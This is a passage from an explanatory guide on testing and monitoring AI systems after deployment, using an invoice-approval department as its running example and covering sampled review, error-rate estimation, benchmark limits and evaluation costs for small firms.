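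The developers also tried sending Claude Opus 4.6 the 13% to 20% of cases that the rules did not settle. Accuracy fell on all three sets, and it fell more on cases that differed more from the original ones. A benchmark score for the model would not have predicted this, because the result depended on which waybills the rules left unsettled.

Auditors still review every waybill, using the system's answer as a reference. This protects the company from the system's error rate of about one in five and supplies graded cases at no extra cost. But if auditors see the system's answer before deciding, it may influence some of their grades. The developers suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip review as accuracy improves. The company would then stop getting grades for those cases, so it would need to review a random sample of them to check whether the system's confidence was justified.

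For the accounts department, a sensible first stage would be a daily list of suspicious invoices. *The Integrator Advantage* recommends invoice exception reports as a pilot project but advises against autonomous payment.

### Sampled review and monitoring

Once the system approves invoices without a clerk, the department has to look for wrong approvals. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of teams that run agents, found that 74% rely on people to check outputs and 52% use a second language model as a judge. In some teams the judge sends low-confidence answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

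The department can review risky invoices more often and still get an unbiased total, provided that it records each invoice's chance of selection, *π<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\text{estimated wrong approvals} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If clerks review one approved photograph in five and one typed invoice in 20, each error they find among the photographs counts as five in the estimate, and each error among the invoices counts as 20. The estimate still leaves out errors the clerks miss.

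Small samples are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. The system in the example approves about 1,800 invoices a month, of which 29 are faulty. A monthly review of 100 randomly chosen approvals would find 1.6 errors on average, and none in one month out of five. If the error rate doubled, the average would rise to 3.2, but even without any change, a monthly review has a 22% chance of finding three or more errors. The department would need several months of results to be confident that the rate had changed.

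The organisation can monitor its inputs with less work, since nobody has to grade them. If photographs rise from 50% to 70% of invoices, it can see the change within days and use the task-mix formula to estimate the likely effect on failures. This monitoring would not detect a new type of fraud that uses ordinary-looking typed invoices.

Complaints can reveal a problem that random review has missed, but they do not give a failure rate. Pan and colleagues advise against calculating one from incident reports unless the number of opportunities for failure is known. Twelve complaints could come from 200 invoices or from 20,000.

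*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops to collect the difficulties organisations face at this stage. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules and its large-scale effects. If clerks stopped reading the invoices but the approval rate held steady, the system would still seem to work as intended, and the problem would appear under how people interact with it.

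Participants said that organisations often lack a baseline to compare later results with, and a threshold at which someone must act. The department could take its baseline from the silent trial and decide in advance that, for example, eight wrong approvals in any three months of sampled reviews will stop automatic payment. Rao and colleagues also report that automated surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy users, and that cost and a shortage of qualified staff deter organisations from monitoring. The report records what practitioners find difficult but does not test any monitoring method, so it is stronger evidence that these problems exist than that any particular solution works.

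### When the test ages or its answers are uncertain

A local evaluation is a small benchmark and has many of the same weaknesses. If developers adjust the prompt until the system handles all 600 invoices, the score will improve more than the system's performance on new invoices. Marks notes that the TEVV-Athlon draft warns of this problem, known as Goodhart's Law, in which a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. The department can develop its prompt on 400 of the invoices and keep the other 200 for a final test.

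Those 200 cases also become less useful as people learn from them, and the whole set becomes outdated as suppliers, rules and software change. But the department receives 2,000 new invoices a month, so it can replace old cases far more easily than the designers of a public benchmark can. It should date each result and retest whenever the system changes.

Rao and colleagues cite research that describes the right answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. An audit in December may reveal a wrong approval from March, so March's failure rate will tend to rise for months after the department first calculates it. Comparing March's rate three months after the month ended with June's rate after one week would make the system seem to have improved. The department should compare rates calculated the same length of time after each month ends.

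Reviewers may still disagree about whether some answers are correct. In 111 of 741 judgements (15%) in NIST's ARIA pilot, graders could not decide whether an application had broken its rules. If the clerks could not agree on 5% of the invoices of each kind, the department could report a range for the failure rate, from 7.7% if it counts all the disputed decisions as correct to 12.7% if it counts them all as failures. If that range is too wide to support a decision, the firm has to clarify its policy before any test can help.

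### Small organisations and shared tests

Cost is a more serious objection. If two clerks each grade 600 invoices, at five minutes an invoice, the work takes 100 hours and costs €3,600 at the rate used so far. That expense is easy to justify when failures may cost about €24,000 a month. A firm with 50 invoices a month and the same failure rates would lose about €600 a month, and it would need a year to collect 600 cases.

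Such a firm can start with a test of 60 invoices, which would cost €360. If the system makes no errors, the firm can put an upper bound of 5% on the system's failure rate. That is too imprecise for a budget but enough to rule out a very poor system. A system that fails on one invoice in five has a 99% chance of failing at least once in the first 20. The firm can then let the system make proposals, have staff check every one, and add the results to its test.

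Small tests can also reveal patterns. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist at a financial institution with 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The 81 answers averaged 23.15 points out of 24. Yet the scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, in one case by nine points. Some of these differences may be due to variation between runs, but the operator could use them to decide which answers to examine first. Meng keeps confirmed failures and retests them after each repair.

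Organisations can share some of the expense of testing. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University that runs large evaluations with panels of remote users, so organisations don't have to build their own tests or expose their data. NIST has set up an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models on private data in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026), which also reduces the risk that the models were trained on the test data.

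If vendors published results for each type of task, as Gans proposes, a small firm could use those too. It would need to know how many cases of each type the vendor tested, what counted as a failure and which configuration the vendor used. Vendor tests and shared tests can't include the firm's own price agreements and approval rules, but even a small local test can.

### When a public benchmark is enough

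A public benchmark is often enough for a first selection. If published results on document work show that 15 of 20 models are far behind, the department doesn't need to test those 15 on its own invoices. Meng considers score-based testing suitable for comparing models when the questions are representative and the models' behaviour is fairly stable. Large gaps are the safest to act on, particularly when they appear in several benchmarks that resemble the department's work. A one-point gap is not enough reason to drop either model from the shortlist.

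A benchmark may also be enough for the final choice when the user can judge each answer at a glance and a mistake does almost no harm, as with drafts of internal meeting invitations, but it is not enough for a system that pays suppliers.

The department can then run the finalists on the same invoices and compare them on the ones that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If one model is right on 30 of these and the other on 12, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the split is 22 to 20, the department may as well choose the cheaper model, unless the more expensive one makes fewer of the €800 mistakes.
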